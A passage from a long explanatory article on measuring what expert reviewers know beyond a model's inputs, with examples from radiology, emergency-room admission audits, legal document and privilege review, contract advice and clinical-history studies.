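The proof uses the fact that, under rational updating, the possible new probabilities average out to the old one. In the project list example, the probability moves to 0.2 for 60% of the emails and to 0.7 for the other 40%, so the average is still 0.4. The old action, averaged over everything the radiologist might say, therefore has the same expected value as it did at the start, V(old probabilities). Subtracting that from the average of V(new probabilities) gives the average boundary regret.

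The identity is a form of a classical result in economics, and Shah and colleagues verified it in the proof checker Lean. The identity reproduces the figures in the table. With equal costs, the reviewer would have left the ambiguous emails unflagged. For each of the 120 emails that move to 0.7, leaving it unflagged costs 0.7 on average and flagging it costs 0.3, so the regret is 0.4. The 180 that move to 0.2 add no regret, so the total is 120 × 0.4 = 48.

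To see how much this matters with real readers, Shah and colleagues took an existing chest X-ray model and the opinions of five radiologists on 500 images. Each radiologist had looked for five conditions, including collapsed lung and an enlarged heart, which gave 25 combinations of reader and condition. The correct answer was the majority view of the other four radiologists. Within each combination, Shah and colleagues measured, image by image, how much the radiologist's opinion improved the model's probabilities, and compared that with boundary regret under three settings of the rewards:

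| Rewards | Treat the condition as present above | Average correlation of predictive gain with boundary regret | Combinations with any boundary regret | Strongest disagreements with zero boundary regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct answers worth the same | 1/2 | +0.48 | 25 of 25 | 11% |
| Finding the condition worth 5 times as much | 1/6 | −0.05 | 25 of 25 | 28% |
| Ruling it out worth 5 times as much | 5/6 | −0.11 | 7 of 25 | 97% |

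The model, the radiologists and the images stayed the same throughout. When the rewards were equal, a radiologist's opinion tended to be most valuable for the decision on the same images where it most improved the prediction. When ruling out disease became the priority, the model's probabilities were so rarely near the decision threshold of 5/6 that a radiologist could flatly disagree with the model without changing the action.

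The last two columns are better evidence than the correlations. The figure of −0.11 comes from only seven combinations, and in a larger run with six versions of the model and eight radiologists, the average correlation in the middle setting was +0.20. The readers also weren't contributing outside knowledge. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) used radiologists' readings from the same collection in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, and note that those radiologists saw only the X-ray. So the experiment confirms that rewards determine whether a second opinion is useful, but it doesn't measure what a patient's history would add.

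Shah and colleagues then asked which cases a hospital should send for review if it can send only a few. Under equal rewards, reviewing the 10% of cases with the highest expected boundary regret raised the average reward across all cases by 0.088. Choosing the cases where the radiologist was likely to add the most predictive information raised it by 0.046, and choosing at random raised it by 0.039. The gain from random choice implies that the model alone was wrong on roughly 40% of images or more, so a better model would leave less for reviewers to correct.

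Choosing the wrong rewards can lead to the wrong cases being reviewed. When finding the condition was worth five times as much, a ranking that assumed equal rewards picked none of the right cases for review budgets up to 20%. The score also needs accurate probabilities. In one set of simulations, Shah and colleagues shifted an estimated probability by about as much as the step from 50% to 73%. This made no difference in some set-ups, but in others the score indicated a benefit in 23% to 51% of the cases that had none.

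### A test for knowledge beyond the record

All these calculations assume that someone already knows how the experts' information relates to the right answer. Often all a hospital or law firm has is a set of past cases, with the recorded facts, the expert's decision and what happened afterwards. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test for such data, called ExpertTest. It checks whether experts were using anything that the recorded facts leave out, and works like this:

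1. Pair up cases whose recorded features are identical, or as close to identical as possible.
2. For each pair, toss a coin. On heads, swap the two decisions, so that each case gets the decision the expert made about the other. Leave the outcomes where they are.
3. Add up the loss for the shuffled data, for example by counting wrong decisions.
4. Repeat many times, and count how often the shuffled decisions do as well as the real ones.

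If the expert uses only the recorded features, plus some randomness, two cases with identical features are interchangeable, so swapping their decisions should improve accuracy as often as it reduces it. If the real decisions are more accurate than nearly all the versions made by randomly swapping decisions within such pairs, the expert must have been telling the cases apart by something that isn't in the record.

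Most swaps don't change the number of errors, because a swap matters only when the pair had different decisions and different outcomes. Suppose two patients look the same on paper, and the doctor admitted the one who turned out to need treatment and sent the other home. Swapping the decisions turns two correct decisions into two mistakes. If the doctor had instead admitted the patient who didn't need treatment and sent home the one who did, the swap would correct both mistakes. The test compares how often swaps add errors with how often they remove them.

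Alur and colleagues ran it on 3,617 patients who came to the emergency rooms of three hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. Physicians decided whether to admit each one. Many hospitals use the Glasgow-Blatchford score for this decision, which rates risk from 0 to 23 based on nine facts such as blood pressure, pulse and hemoglobin. Alur and colleagues counted an admission as correct if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and came back with bleeding within 30 days.

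By that standard the physicians were 55% accurate, while a rule that admitted everyone with a score above 7 was 79% accurate. Yet when Alur and colleagues paired all but one of the patients by the nine facts, swapping the physicians' decisions within a pair raised the number of errors in 66 of the 1,808 pairs and lowered it in only 4. None of 1,000 random reshufflings did as well as the physicians' actual decisions (p < 0.001). Some pairs differed slightly, but the 1,000 closest were identical on all nine facts, and among those, swapping raised the number of errors in 42 pairs and lowered it in 2.

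The test doesn't identify what the physicians noticed. Alur and colleagues suggest blood thinners as an example, since these can make bleeding much worse and are not part of the score. A physician can ask the patient about them. "Beyond the record" here means only beyond the nine facts. The hospital's files may well include whether a patient takes blood thinners, and if so, a model given more of the file could use that information too.

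### How an expert can be less accurate and still know more

Part of the physicians' low accuracy comes from caution. They admitted 86% of patients, though only about 42% turned out to need it. They admitted 99% of those who did, while the rule with a threshold of 7 identified 73%. At these rates, across the whole group, the physicians sent home about 15 people who should have stayed, and the rule would have sent home about 410. The physicians also admitted roughly 1,590 people unnecessarily, compared with roughly 340 for the rule. If sending home one patient who needs care is worse than about three unnecessary admissions, the physicians did better. But the rule compares better with the physicians at a lower threshold. Admitting everyone with a score above 2 identified 97% of the patients who needed admission and was 66% accurate.

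Caution can't fully explain findings like this, because an expert can also handle the recorded facts badly. In the example of the 1,000 invented emails, a reviewer who knows the case thoroughly might label all 300 ambiguous ones correctly but, being tired, get 140 of the 700 easy ones wrong. That reviewer would be 86% accurate, two points below a perfect reader with no case file. The firm would do much better to give the easy emails to software and the ambiguous ones to the reviewer, but if it looked only at accuracy, it would replace the reviewer with software.

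Alur and colleagues give a mathematical version in which the outcome is the sum of a recorded quantity X, an unrecorded quantity U and some noise. An algorithm receives only X and uses it perfectly. The expert sees both quantities but notices only whether each is positive or negative, and their predictions include some noise. In simulations, the expert's average squared error was 2.67, twice the algorithm's 1.33. ExpertTest still detected the expert's use of U in 94% of runs. When Alur and colleagues gave the test both X and U, so that there was nothing left to detect, it raised a false alarm in 3% of runs.

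### Where the test breaks down

ExpertTest needs pairs of cases with matching recorded features, and these become scarcer as the number of features grows. Pairing cases that are only roughly alike is risky, because the expert may be responding to the recorded difference between them. Alur and colleagues ran a simulation with 500 cases and only three features, in which the expert had no outside knowledge. When they paired every case, even those without a close match, the test wrongly detected outside knowledge every time.

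The test can also miss knowledge that experts do have. In another simulation, with 200 cases and recorded features that didn't help predict the outcome, the test detected the expert's knowledge in at least 80% of runs only when the expert was right about 75% of the time or more. Finding nothing in a small sample is therefore weak evidence that the experts have nothing to add.

The most serious difficulty arises when the decision affects the outcome. A patient in a hospital bed can have an urgent procedure the next day, while a patient at home has to come back for one, and the data won't include it if they go to a different hospital system. Even if physicians admitted people at random, admitted patients might therefore be recorded as needing a procedure more often, and swaps would tend to raise the loss. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that the test assumes decisions don't change outcomes.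 A separate specialist usually decided on the procedure, and they did count patients who returned to the same system. This makes the problem smaller but probably doesn't remove it, and some of the 66 swaps may reflect it.

Long inputs such as emails or X-rays almost never match exactly, so one alternative is to pair cases that a particular model scores the same. In the emergency data, pairing patients by their Glasgow-Blatchford score gave much the same result, 71 swaps to 5. But this is a weaker test, because two emails with the same score can have very different text, and an expert who tells them apart may simply be a better reader than the model. Only pairs with identical inputs can show that the expert had information from elsewhere.

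### Cases that look the same to a whole class of models

Alur, Raghavan and Shah extended the idea from single models to whole classes of them. They look for groups of cases within which no model in the class can make useful distinctions, meaning that the covariance between any model's prediction and the outcome (a measure of how much the two move together) is close to zero. If an expert's predictions track the outcome within such a group, the expert is adding something that the whole class lacks. The three also prove that a line fitted within the group from the expert's prediction to the outcome has a squared error lower than that of every model in the class by at least four times the square of the covariance between the expert's prediction and the outcome, minus a small allowance for imperfect grouping.

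They tried this on eight leading X-ray models and three radiologists, checking 500 images for collapsed lungs. Overall, the radiologists were no better than the models. But for 148 patients (29.6% of the total), all eight models reported a collapsed lung. One radiologist correctly cleared 43% of the patients in this group who didn't have the condition, but missed 16% of those who did. Whether that is an improvement on the models depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, as it did with the emails.

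Since these radiologists worked from the image alone, the gain must come from skill or from a blind spot that the eight models share. Alur and colleagues also report a case where extra information probably did help. People looked at photos of groups who had just tried to solve an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had succeeded. The models used 33 features extracted from each photo, such as the number of people and their ages. The best-performing set of people was right 67% of the time, compared with 72% for Alur and colleagues' own predictor. But people's guesses still helped to predict success among photos that this predictor scored alike. A photo shows expressions and posture, much of which a list of features leaves out.

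Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) used the new method on the same emergency-room patients in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*. Matching on the nine facts had split 2,893 of them into 669 groups, most with only a handful of people, so it was impossible to tell which patients benefited from a physician's judgment. The new method needed only seven groups. Within those groups, physicians' decisions still carried information, but it improved predictions little on average. Adding the physician's decision to the prediction lowered the squared error from 0.144 to 0.136 among the 724 patients held back for testing, a difference that was not statistically significant.

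The information was concentrated in one of the seven groups. A policy that consulted physicians only for that group, and followed a fixed rule for the rest, would automate 86% of decisions. It would admit 54% of the patients who didn't need to stay, down from 77%. But it would also admit only 97.4% of those who did, down from 99.7%, and Alur and colleagues point out that clinical guidelines expect at least 99%. So although the physicians' extra knowledge is real, a hospital that follows the guidelines couldn't use this policy to consult them on only a few patients.

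*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) offers a more direct way to measure the value of private knowledge. It starts with the best score anyone could achieve from the model's inputs, then checks whether that score rises when the human decisions are added to those inputs. Because the score reflects the payoffs of the actual decision, knowledge that never changes an action adds nothing to it. If the model's inputs are too rich to use perfectly, this check alone doesn't separate knowledge from skill, so a fair comparison also needs to vary who gets the context.

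All of these tests need a right answer that doesn't come from the expert being tested, and document review rarely has one. In the emergency room, the right answer was whether the patient bled. In a privilege review, the reference label is usually a lawyer's own decision, so that lawyer's decisions will predict the labels even when they are wrong. A law firm that wanted to run ExpertTest on its reviewers would need rulings from a judge, or labels from a second lawyer who knew the case and hadn't seen the first one's decisions. The second lawyer's labels would still be an imperfect substitute, since two people on the same team may share a mistaken idea about Dana.

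## Legal review: relevance, privilege and contracts

When a model is graded against a lawyer's decision, its score depends partly on what the lawyer knows about the matter beyond the document. The size of this effect differs between decisions about relevance, privilege, and whether a client should sign a contract.

### How a lawyer decides relevance

Suppose the other side in the manufacturer's lawsuit asks for every document about delays in shipping a particular pump. A lawyer reviewing the Dana email first reads the wording of that request, then the pleadings, which set out each side's claims and defenses. If the complaint accuses the manufacturer of delivering pumps late, an email about holding a shipment may well be relevant. Neither step requires knowing the history of the case, because the request and the pleadings are written documents that anyone can paste into a model's instructions.

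The reviewer next needs to know the history of the matter, because the two sides often negotiate a narrower request. Suppose they have agreed by letter to exclude shipments to Canada, and Dana's shipment was going to Toronto. The email is then not responsive, even though it fits the wording of the request. To classify it correctly, the reviewer needs the letter from the correspondence file and the destination from the shipping records.

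What counts as responsive also depends on the lead lawyer's view, which changes. If a witness testifies in May that a customs inquiry delayed the pumps, the lead lawyer may decide that emails about export rules are responsive. An email that a reviewer correctly marked non-responsive in April would then be responsive, although its text is the same.

Lawyers who have had to decide how broadly to read a request for documents describe the decision as partly strategic. *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2010) quotes lead lawyers from the 2008 Legal Track of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a research exercise in which teams searched a large collection of documents for mock lawsuits. The lead lawyers wrote that the decision depends on the risk of handing documents over, who is asking, whether the client is willing to face a challenge for producing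 too little, and how much the client knows at that point. Lawyers "draw these lines differently for different types of opponents", they wrote, and concluded that nobody could completely automate document review.

Roitblat and colleagues think that conclusion doesn't follow. A lawyer who reads a request more broadly for one opponent than for another is mostly moving a threshold, and software can move a threshold too. To separate the threshold from the ability to tell responsive documents from the rest, they use a measure from signal detection theory called d′ ("d-prime"):

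> d′ = z(share of responsive documents marked responsive) − z(share of non-responsive documents marked responsive)

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A reviewer who marks more of everything raises both terms, which leaves d′ roughly unchanged.

This is a good reply when the lead lawyer wants more or fewer documents of the same kind. It doesn't cover the change in May, when the lawyer starts wanting a different kind. Lowering the threshold would bring in more emails about late pumps, but without information about the customs inquiry, the model has no basis for ranking emails about export rules higher.

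### Asking the lead lawyer

Each request in the TREC Legal Track had a Topic Authority, who played the part of the lead lawyer. The track's *Interactive Task Guidelines* describe this person as a senior litigator who has to certify to the court that the client's response is complete and accurate, and who weighs pragmatic legal considerations as well as relevance to the subject. According to Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2010) in *Overview of the TREC 2010 Legal Track*, the role is needed because people may disagree about relevance in general, but a vendor working for a client has to apply one interpretation, that of the client and its lawyers.

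Each team could use up to ten hours of the Topic Authority's time to ask questions by email, arrange calls, or send in sample documents for a ruling. Most teams used little of this time. In 2010, 15 of the 18 pairings of a team with a Topic Authority used less than half of it, and some used less than an hour. The lead lawyers of 2009 had already expressed surprise at how little time teams used, in reflections that the TREC Legal Track published. They also thought that some teams didn't know how to ask questions that would clarify the scope of a request, and a few of them suggested requiring a minimum amount of contact.

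Even when a knowledgeable lawyer was available for free, the teams that needed the lawyer's knowledge mostly didn't ask for it. One likely reason is that a team can't easily ask about a distinction it hasn't noticed. A model allowed to ask questions would face the same difficulty, though it might ask more of them.

### How far lawyers agree with each other

Roitblat and colleagues studied disagreement in a real matter, in which the US Department of Justice had demanded documents about Verizon's purchase of MCI, another telephone company. Over about four months, 225 attorneys reviewed 1.6 million items at a cost of $13.6 million, or roughly $8.50 per document. About two years later, two teams of five experienced reviewers re-read a random sample of 5,000 documents without being told the original decisions.

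The two teams agreed on 70% of the documents. Patrick Oot, a senior Verizon litigator and co-author of the study, then settled the 1,487 disagreements. He knew the specifics of the matter but had not taken part in the original review. The table compares the results with the original attorneys' decisions. The last row shows the result of marking every document non-responsive.

| Reviewer | Agreement with the original review | Share of the 488 originally responsive documents found |
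|---|---|---|
| Team A | 75.6% | 49% |
| Team B | 72.0% | 54% |
| Both teams, after Oot settled their disagreements | 79.8% | 44% |
| Marking nothing responsive | 90.2% | 0% |

The third row is only weak evidence that knowing the matter brings a reviewer closer to the right answer. Oot marked only about a quarter of the disputed documents responsive, and a reviewer who says "no" more often will agree more with any review that found few responsive documents. The d′ scores, which allow for this, improved only slightly, from about 0.75 for each team to 0.835 after Oot's decisions.

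The study is a weak test of matter knowledge, though. Oot ruled only on the disagreements, so the 580 documents that both teams had marked responsive kept that label whether or not Oot would have agreed. The original decisions are also a doubtful standard. Roitblat and colleagues note that few, if any, of the 225 attorneys started with much detailed knowledge of the business issues, the case strategy or the consequences of producing more or fewer documents. They worked up to 16 hours a day, seven days a week, and fatigue surely caused some of their decisions.

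Two commercial programs agreed with the original review slightly more often than the teams did, on 83.2% and 83.6% of documents across the whole collection. One of them had been trained partly on the decisions Oot had settled. Roitblat and colleagues reasonably concluded that software was no less accurate than a second team of people. The bottom row of the table shows why the agreement figures alone would not have supported this conclusion.

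Agreement is even lower when more reviewers are compared. Barnett and Godjevac had seven review groups code the same 28,000 documents. All seven gave the same answer on 43% of them, including only 9% that they all coded "responsive".

In *Inconsistent Assessment of Responsiveness in E-Discovery*, the first version of their study of overturned decisions, Grossman and Cormack (2011) judged most of those decisions to be plain mistakes, although they had expected to find that relevance was a matter of opinion. One request asked for anything about destroying documents, and a contract attorney had marked as non-responsive an email in which the writer planned to be "shredding 'till 11am". A reviewer could get that one right without knowing the history of the case. They thought an email about which vault should hold some original guarantees was arguable, since it concerned storage more than keeping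 or destroying documents.

They estimated that only about 0.45% of all the documents assessed were arguable. Teams had appealed about 5% of the first decisions, the lead lawyers had upheld about 90% of those appeals, and perhaps 10% of the upheld appeals were borderline (0.05 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0045). This estimate is probably too low because it assumes that the documents nobody appealed contain few hard cases. Cormack and colleagues later acknowledged that where teams appealed few decisions, many first-pass errors probably went uncorrected.

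The two studies are compatible because the Verizon review, unlike the mock lawsuits, had a real client and a strategy that few of the reviewers knew. The Verizon reviewers probably made many slips of the "shredding" kind and also had disagreements that better information would have resolved, but we can't tell from Roitblat and colleagues' figures how many of each there were.

### Who set the labels in tests of AI

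*Beyond the Bar* tested GPT-4 during a live lawsuit with about 134,000 documents, with reference labels set by senior attorneys on the case. Against those labels, GPT-4 had 96% recall and 60% precision, while the contract attorneys who did the first review had 55% recall and 91% precision. GPT-4 had received only the initial review protocol. The contract attorneys had learned about the case as they worked, and the senior attorneys had "additional knowledge of the case".

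GPT-4 therefore found nearly all the responsive documents with less information than anyone else involved. This suggests that, in this lawsuit, a good protocol and the document's text were usually enough to recognize a responsive document. GPT-4's lower precision is harder to interpret. The senior attorneys may have excluded some of the documents it wrongly flagged because of something they knew, and GPT-4 may have misread others.

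The labels were also not independent of the decisions they were used to grade, because the senior attorneys could see what GPT-4 and the contract attorneys had decided. When both had said "not responsive", the senior attorneys overruled them on 3 of 90 sampled documents. When the two disagreed, the senior attorneys sided with GPT-4 on 98 documents and with the contract attorneys on 114. A lawyer who sees two matching answers has little reason to question them, so the senior attorneys may have missed some errors that GPT-4 and the contract attorneys shared.

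A more recent test avoids part of this problem. In *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, Keeling, Mangum and colleagues used 1,600 documents, mainly emails and attachments, from a closed matter in which a company had answered a regulator's subpoena. They ran the documents through Relativity's aiR for Review, which they understood to be using a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Recall was 89% and precision 85% in an early version of their article, but 83.9% and 84.7% in the final version, published in the Journal of Technology Law & Policy's *13th Annual UF Law E-Discovery Conference* (2026).

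The two attorneys who had led the original review set the labels, and they knew the matter very well. They had the review's protocol and its question-and-answer log, which gave them at least part of the lead lawyer's changing view in writing. They were told not to defer to the software's predictions or to the earlier coding, and they wrote down their reasons for every document.

Some of that knowledge also reached the software. The first prompt came from the original protocol, and the tool's template has spaces for an overview of the matter, important people and their aliases, organizations, special terms and other context. Keeling and colleagues then tried the prompt on two sets of 50 documents. After each set, reviewers from the original matter explained where they disagreed with the software, and the team rewrote the prompt. Both times, the software had treated ordinary industry terms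 as signs of relevance, which someone who knew the business would not have done. The result shows how well software can do with the lead lawyers' guidance, not how well it would do with the documents alone.

The software also had a "borderline" rating, and this is how its ratings compared with the lead attorneys' labels:

| Software's rating | Documents | Of these, responsive according to the lead attorneys |
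|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 554 | 469 |
| Borderline | 368 | 69 |
| Not relevant | 600 | 10 |
| Junk (no useful content) | 62 | 2 |
| Error | 16 | 9 |

The headline figures treat borderline documents as not responsive. By that count the software missed 90 responsive documents, but it had rated 69 of them borderline and only 10 "not relevant". Treating every borderline document as responsive raises recall to 96.2% and lowers precision to 58.4%. The borderline group contains about 4.3 non-responsive documents for each responsive one, so including it is worthwhile if missing a responsive document is more than 4.3 times as bad as flagging a non-responsive one.

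The remaining errors could be due to missing history, poor reading by the software or inconsistent labels. The two attorneys split the 1,600 documents with no overlap, so we can't tell how often they would have disagreed. Their notes might show how many errors depended on a fact from outside the document. Keeling and colleagues don't report this number, but doing so would take little work and would be valuable in any study of this kind.

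Redgrave's later comparison used public documents from the opioid archive and had no client, so this expert had no matter history in the usual sense. Keeling explains in *Results Are In* that the expert first labelled the sample without seeing the software's output. He then looked again at 151 documents that he had marked non-responsive and the software had marked responsive, this time with the software's reasons, and changed his mind on 10.

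Those 10 changes would raise the software's precision from about 29% to about 33%. They also show that a careful expert misses things, or at least can be persuaded that he has. But the expert rechecked only documents where a change would favor the software. Rechecking documents he had marked responsive and the software had rejected might have moved the figures the other way.

### Where issue coding went wrong

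Lawyers also sort documents by issue, for example by which part of a subpoena each one falls under. Keeling and colleagues tested the software on the ten issues that reviewers had used most often in the original matter, with mixed results.

Issue 1 covered only 2023. The software found all 17 documents that belonged to it and wrongly added 76 others, many of them apparently from other years. It received each document's extracted text but not the file's date, so even a better model would have had to guess the year whenever the text didn't give it. A filter on the date field would have fixed much of the problem without any AI.

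Issue 5 was mostly about spreadsheets and charts. The original reviewers had assigned 57 documents to it and the software assigned 23, with 13 in common. People could see the layout of a chart, but the software received only the text a program had extracted. Issue 8 didn't have this problem, and the software was right about all 50 documents it picked, though it missed 11.

EDRM's *Case Study*, which covers nine related issues, describes a similar pattern. The same software generally did well on issues that required careful reading, but less well when an issue depended on a date or on a rule with several parts, such as a requirement that the document name a certain company and discuss a certain topic. A rule with several parts can depend only on the text, so trouble applying one looks more like a lack of skill than a lack of outside knowledge.

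The hardest documents were the company's workpapers, a kind of record specific to its industry. Each had a cover page, added when the company first collected the workpapers, to give reviewers context. The software processed the cover page and the workpaper separately, as two unconnected files. It also couldn't open the supporting documents that many workpapers linked to, or detect which checklist boxes were ticked, because ticks are lost when a file is converted to text. After trying a sample, the team gave up on using the software to code issues in these documents. They suggest that merging the text of each cover page with its workpaper would have helped.

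None of this required deep knowledge of the case. The date, the cover page and the ticks were all in the company's files, where human reviewers could see them. The model could have used the date and the cover page without any new skill. The original reviewers weren't very reliable on issues either. They disagreed with the software on at least one issue for 380 documents. The lead attorneys sided entirely with the software on 167 of these and entirely with the original reviewer on 126, and gave a mixed verdict on the other 87.

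### Privilege: a different fact at each step

Privilege review calls on matter history earlier and more often than relevance review does. Most of the questions a reviewer has to answer concern events, and the records of those events are in different places:

| Question | Where the answer usually is |
|---|---|
| Is anyone involved a lawyer? | A staff directory or a list of outside law firms |
| In what capacity did the lawyer act? | The message itself, a job description, or the memory of the people involved |
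| Who else received it, and why? | The email header for the names, and an engagement letter or a colleague for the reason |
| Did anyone expect litigation at the time? | A demand letter, or an instruction to preserve documents |
| Has anyone waived protection? | Earlier productions, court filings, and agreements between the two sides |

The question about litigation matters because American law separately protects work product, meaning material that a party or its lawyer prepares because it expects a lawsuit. Suppose a warehouse manager summarizes why the pumps were late. If the manager writes such a summary every month, it is an ordinary business record, but if Dana asked for it the day after a customer threatened to sue, it may well be work product. The wording could be identical in both cases, so the reviewer has to know about the threat and Dana's request.

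A company can also waive one protection for a document while keeping another. Sanmina's memos lost their attorney-client privilege when the company gave them to DLA Piper, but the court held that this did not waive work-product protection, because it didn't make the memos available to an adversary. Sanmina later used the memos to defend its tax deduction, which waived work-product protection only for their factual parts. A reviewer who had only the memos could not have worked this out, because the disclosure and later use happened after the lawyers wrote them.

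The parties often agree that handing over a privileged document by accident doesn't waive the privilege. So a reviewer who finds that the other side already has the Dana email also needs to know whether such an agreement exists and whether the company has asked for the email back.

### What privilege software gets from lawyers

Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026) describes how one of the law firm's attorneys supplied some of these facts to Relativity's aiR for Privilege software for a collection of about 500,000 documents in an antitrust case. The software didn't need a prompt, but someone had to decide whether each law firm, lawyer and third party in the documents was on the client's side or against it, and therefore whether their presence created privilege, broke it or made no difference.

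This took an attorney close to two weeks of focused work, including research into individual documents to find out the role of each person or firm. If that means 80 hours, it averages about half a second for each of the half a million documents. The work is feasible because one fact about Dana applies to every email that mentions Dana. A fact about a single phone call helps with perhaps one or two emails, and nobody could collect such facts for the whole set in the same time.

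The list mostly helps with the first question in the table and part of the third. It helps less with capacity, because a lawyer who gives both legal and business advice has only one entry. In Sanmina's case, it could also have led the software to the wrong answer, because a sensible person would have listed DLA Piper as on the client's side.

National Law Review's *Rethink Privilege Review from the Ground Up With Advanced AI* (2026), an article from the legal services company Epiq, describes some everyday problems. People use nicknames, lawyers move to other firms, and employees summarize legal advice without saying which lawyer gave it. Any litigator will recognize these problems, but Epiq sells software that it says can handle them, and that claim needs independent testing. The Dana email already has one of these problems, since Dana neither sent nor received it and appears only by first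 name.

The software sorted documents into more categories than "privileged" and "not privileged". One in-between category held messages to or from a lawyer with no apparent legal advice, and another held documents with legal jargon but no apparent lawyer. A "borderline" category held documents the software could not clearly classify. The Arnold & Porter author used these categories to decide what people should check first, and made little use of the software's written reasons.

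The categories are useful because they separate documents that need different facts. For a message to a lawyer with no obvious advice in it, reviewers often need to know what the client wanted from the lawyer. Where there is jargon but no lawyer, they may need the name of the person who gave the advice. "Borderline" is less informative because it could include emails that one phone call would settle, emails that the software has misread, and emails on which two senior lawyers would disagree even with the full file. Arnold & Porter gives no count for any category and doesn't say how the human reviewers decided them, so readers can't estimate how large each group was.

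The account also doesn't give recall or precision. Its main figure is a saving of about 75% against the estimated cost of having contract attorneys read everything. The author agrees with the vendor that the software flags broadly to miss as little as possible, and stresses that people still had to check a significant amount of its work. This is useful evidence about cost and workflow from someone who did the job, but it doesn't show that the software decides privilege as well as a lawyer who knows the matter.

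### Contracts: advice depends on the client

Now suppose the manufacturer is about to sign a supply contract containing this clause:

> Supplier's total liability under this agreement will not exceed the fees paid in the previous twelve months.

A competent reader can explain what this clause does, but whether to accept it depends on which side the client is on. The clause protects the manufacturer if it is the supplier, but if it is the buyer, one defective part could cost it far more than a year's fees. One line in the instructions is enough to tell a model which side it is working for.

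The contract doesn't show how much bargaining power each side has. A buyer with three other suppliers to choose from can insist on a higher limit, but one that needs a part from this supplier by Friday probably can't. A lawyer who fights over the clause anyway may damage the deal.

Past concessions also affect negotiations. If the supplier agreed to double the limit last year, the buyer's lawyer will ask for the same again. If the buyer accepted the low limit last year, the supplier will want to know what has changed. Last year's contract is on file, but the reason for its terms may not be. For example, the buyer may have accepted the low limit in return for a discount that has since ended.

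The client's appetite for risk can be put into numbers. Suppose the fees are $200,000 a year, and each year there is a 2% chance of a defect that costs the buyer $3 million. The clause leaves $2.8 million of that loss with the buyer, or $56,000 a year on average. If the supplier offers to raise the limit to $3 million for an extra $40,000 a year, a buyer that cares only about average cost should accept, and one whose insurance already covers the loss should refuse. A small company that would go bankrupt if it lost $2.8 million might sensibly pay $100,000 a year for the higher limit. The clause is worded the same for all three, but a model that gave them the same advice would be wrong for at least one.

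Much contract work requires little knowledge beyond the document. A reviewer may only have to find the liability clause or say whether it departs from the client's standard terms. Given those terms, a person or a model can do this from the text. A score on these tasks is weak evidence of whether the reviewer would give good advice on accepting the clause.

### Contract and research tests with the same input

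Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products, tested both lawyers and software for its February 2025 report on legal AI and its October 2025 report on legal research. In both tests, the lawyers got the same instructions and context as the software, so neither had any matter history to draw on.

In the February report, the lawyers did better than the software at redlining (marking proposed changes in a contract). They knew no more about the client than the software did, so their advantage must have come from skill and general professional knowledge. In October, the software did better overall on research questions. Giving both sides the same information is fair for questions about what the law is, because they depend little on any one client. In practice, though, a lawyer also has to work out which question the client's problem raises, and the person who set the test had already done that.

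LegalBenchmarks.ai compared lawyers with AI tools on 30 contract-drafting tasks in September 2025. It rated the lawyers' drafts reliable on 56.7% of the tasks and the best tool's drafts on 73.3%. If each had one attempt per task, that is 17 tasks against 22. The difference could easily be due to chance, especially since 73.3% was the highest score among the tools. The result is decent evidence that good software was at least competitive with lawyers at drafting from written instructions in 2025. Because a test like this involves no long-standing clients, it doesn't show how the software would compare with a lawyer who had negotiated for the same client for years.

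In one case in the LegalBenchmarks.ai report, the drafter had to read the parties' details from a screenshot. A tool that gets those details wrong has misread the image, though the error could easily be mistaken for missing context. The information was in the tool's input, so a model that reads images better would fix the problem. The ticked boxes in Keeling and colleagues' workpapers look like the same problem, but the conversion to text had removed the ticks before the software received anything, so even a model that reads images perfectly would have done no better.

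## Medical review: reading with and without the patient's history

Comparisons between lawyers and software rarely show how much a lawyer's outside knowledge helps, because the lawyer and the software also differ in skill. Medical researchers can avoid this problem by giving the same doctor the same X-ray twice, once with the patient's history and once without. A consistent difference in accuracy must then come from the history.

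### One reader, one image, two readings

This design also reduces the effect of reviewer noise, which mostly cancels out over hundreds of readings. Memory is a bigger worry, since a radiologist who recognizes an image may repeat the earlier answer, or may do better just from seeing it a second time. To limit this, researchers can leave a few weeks between the readings and vary which version comes first. A law firm could use the same method to measure what a staff directory adds to privilege review, by having its lawyers review the Dana email and a few hundred others twice, once with the directory and once without.

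Loy and Irwig (2004), in *Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests Read With and Without Clinical Information*, reviewed 16 articles that used this design. Overall, readers were more accurate with clinical information, and it didn't make them significantly less accurate in any article. The benefit was smaller in the ten articles that used patients' actual information than in the six where researchers made up a plausible history. Loy and Irwig don't explain why in their abstract, but one likely reason is that a researcher who invents a history includes something useful, while a busy doctor's real note may contain only "chest pain".

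A later review by Yapp and colleagues was slightly less favorable. According to Health Imaging's *What impact do clinical histories have on radiologists' diagnostic performance?*, 15 of the review's 22 studies found that history improved performance, six found no significant change, and one found that performance got worse.

The size of the benefit varies a great deal. *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting*, another review, gives figures from three studies for sensitivity (the medical name for recall) and specificity (the share of people without the condition whom the reader correctly clears):

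| Study | Sensitivity without and with history | Specificity without and with history |
|---|---|---|
| Doubilet and Herman | 38% → 84% | No improvement |
| Mullins and colleagues | 38% → 52% | 89% → 96% for CT, 95% → 98% for MRI |
| Sarwar and colleagues | 67% → 73% | 93% → 94% |

The first row has the largest gain but is the hardest to interpret, because the readers may simply have lowered their threshold for reporting a finding. A lower threshold can't explain the second row, where readers found more disease and raised fewer false alarms.

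In *Value of Clinical Information on Radiology Reports in Oncological Imaging*, three readers each assessed scans from 84 patients. They were right about the primary tumor in 195 of 252 readings (77%) without the patient's history and in 219 (87%) with it. But 64 of the patients had active cancer, and a history that mentions a known cancer gives the reader much of the answer.

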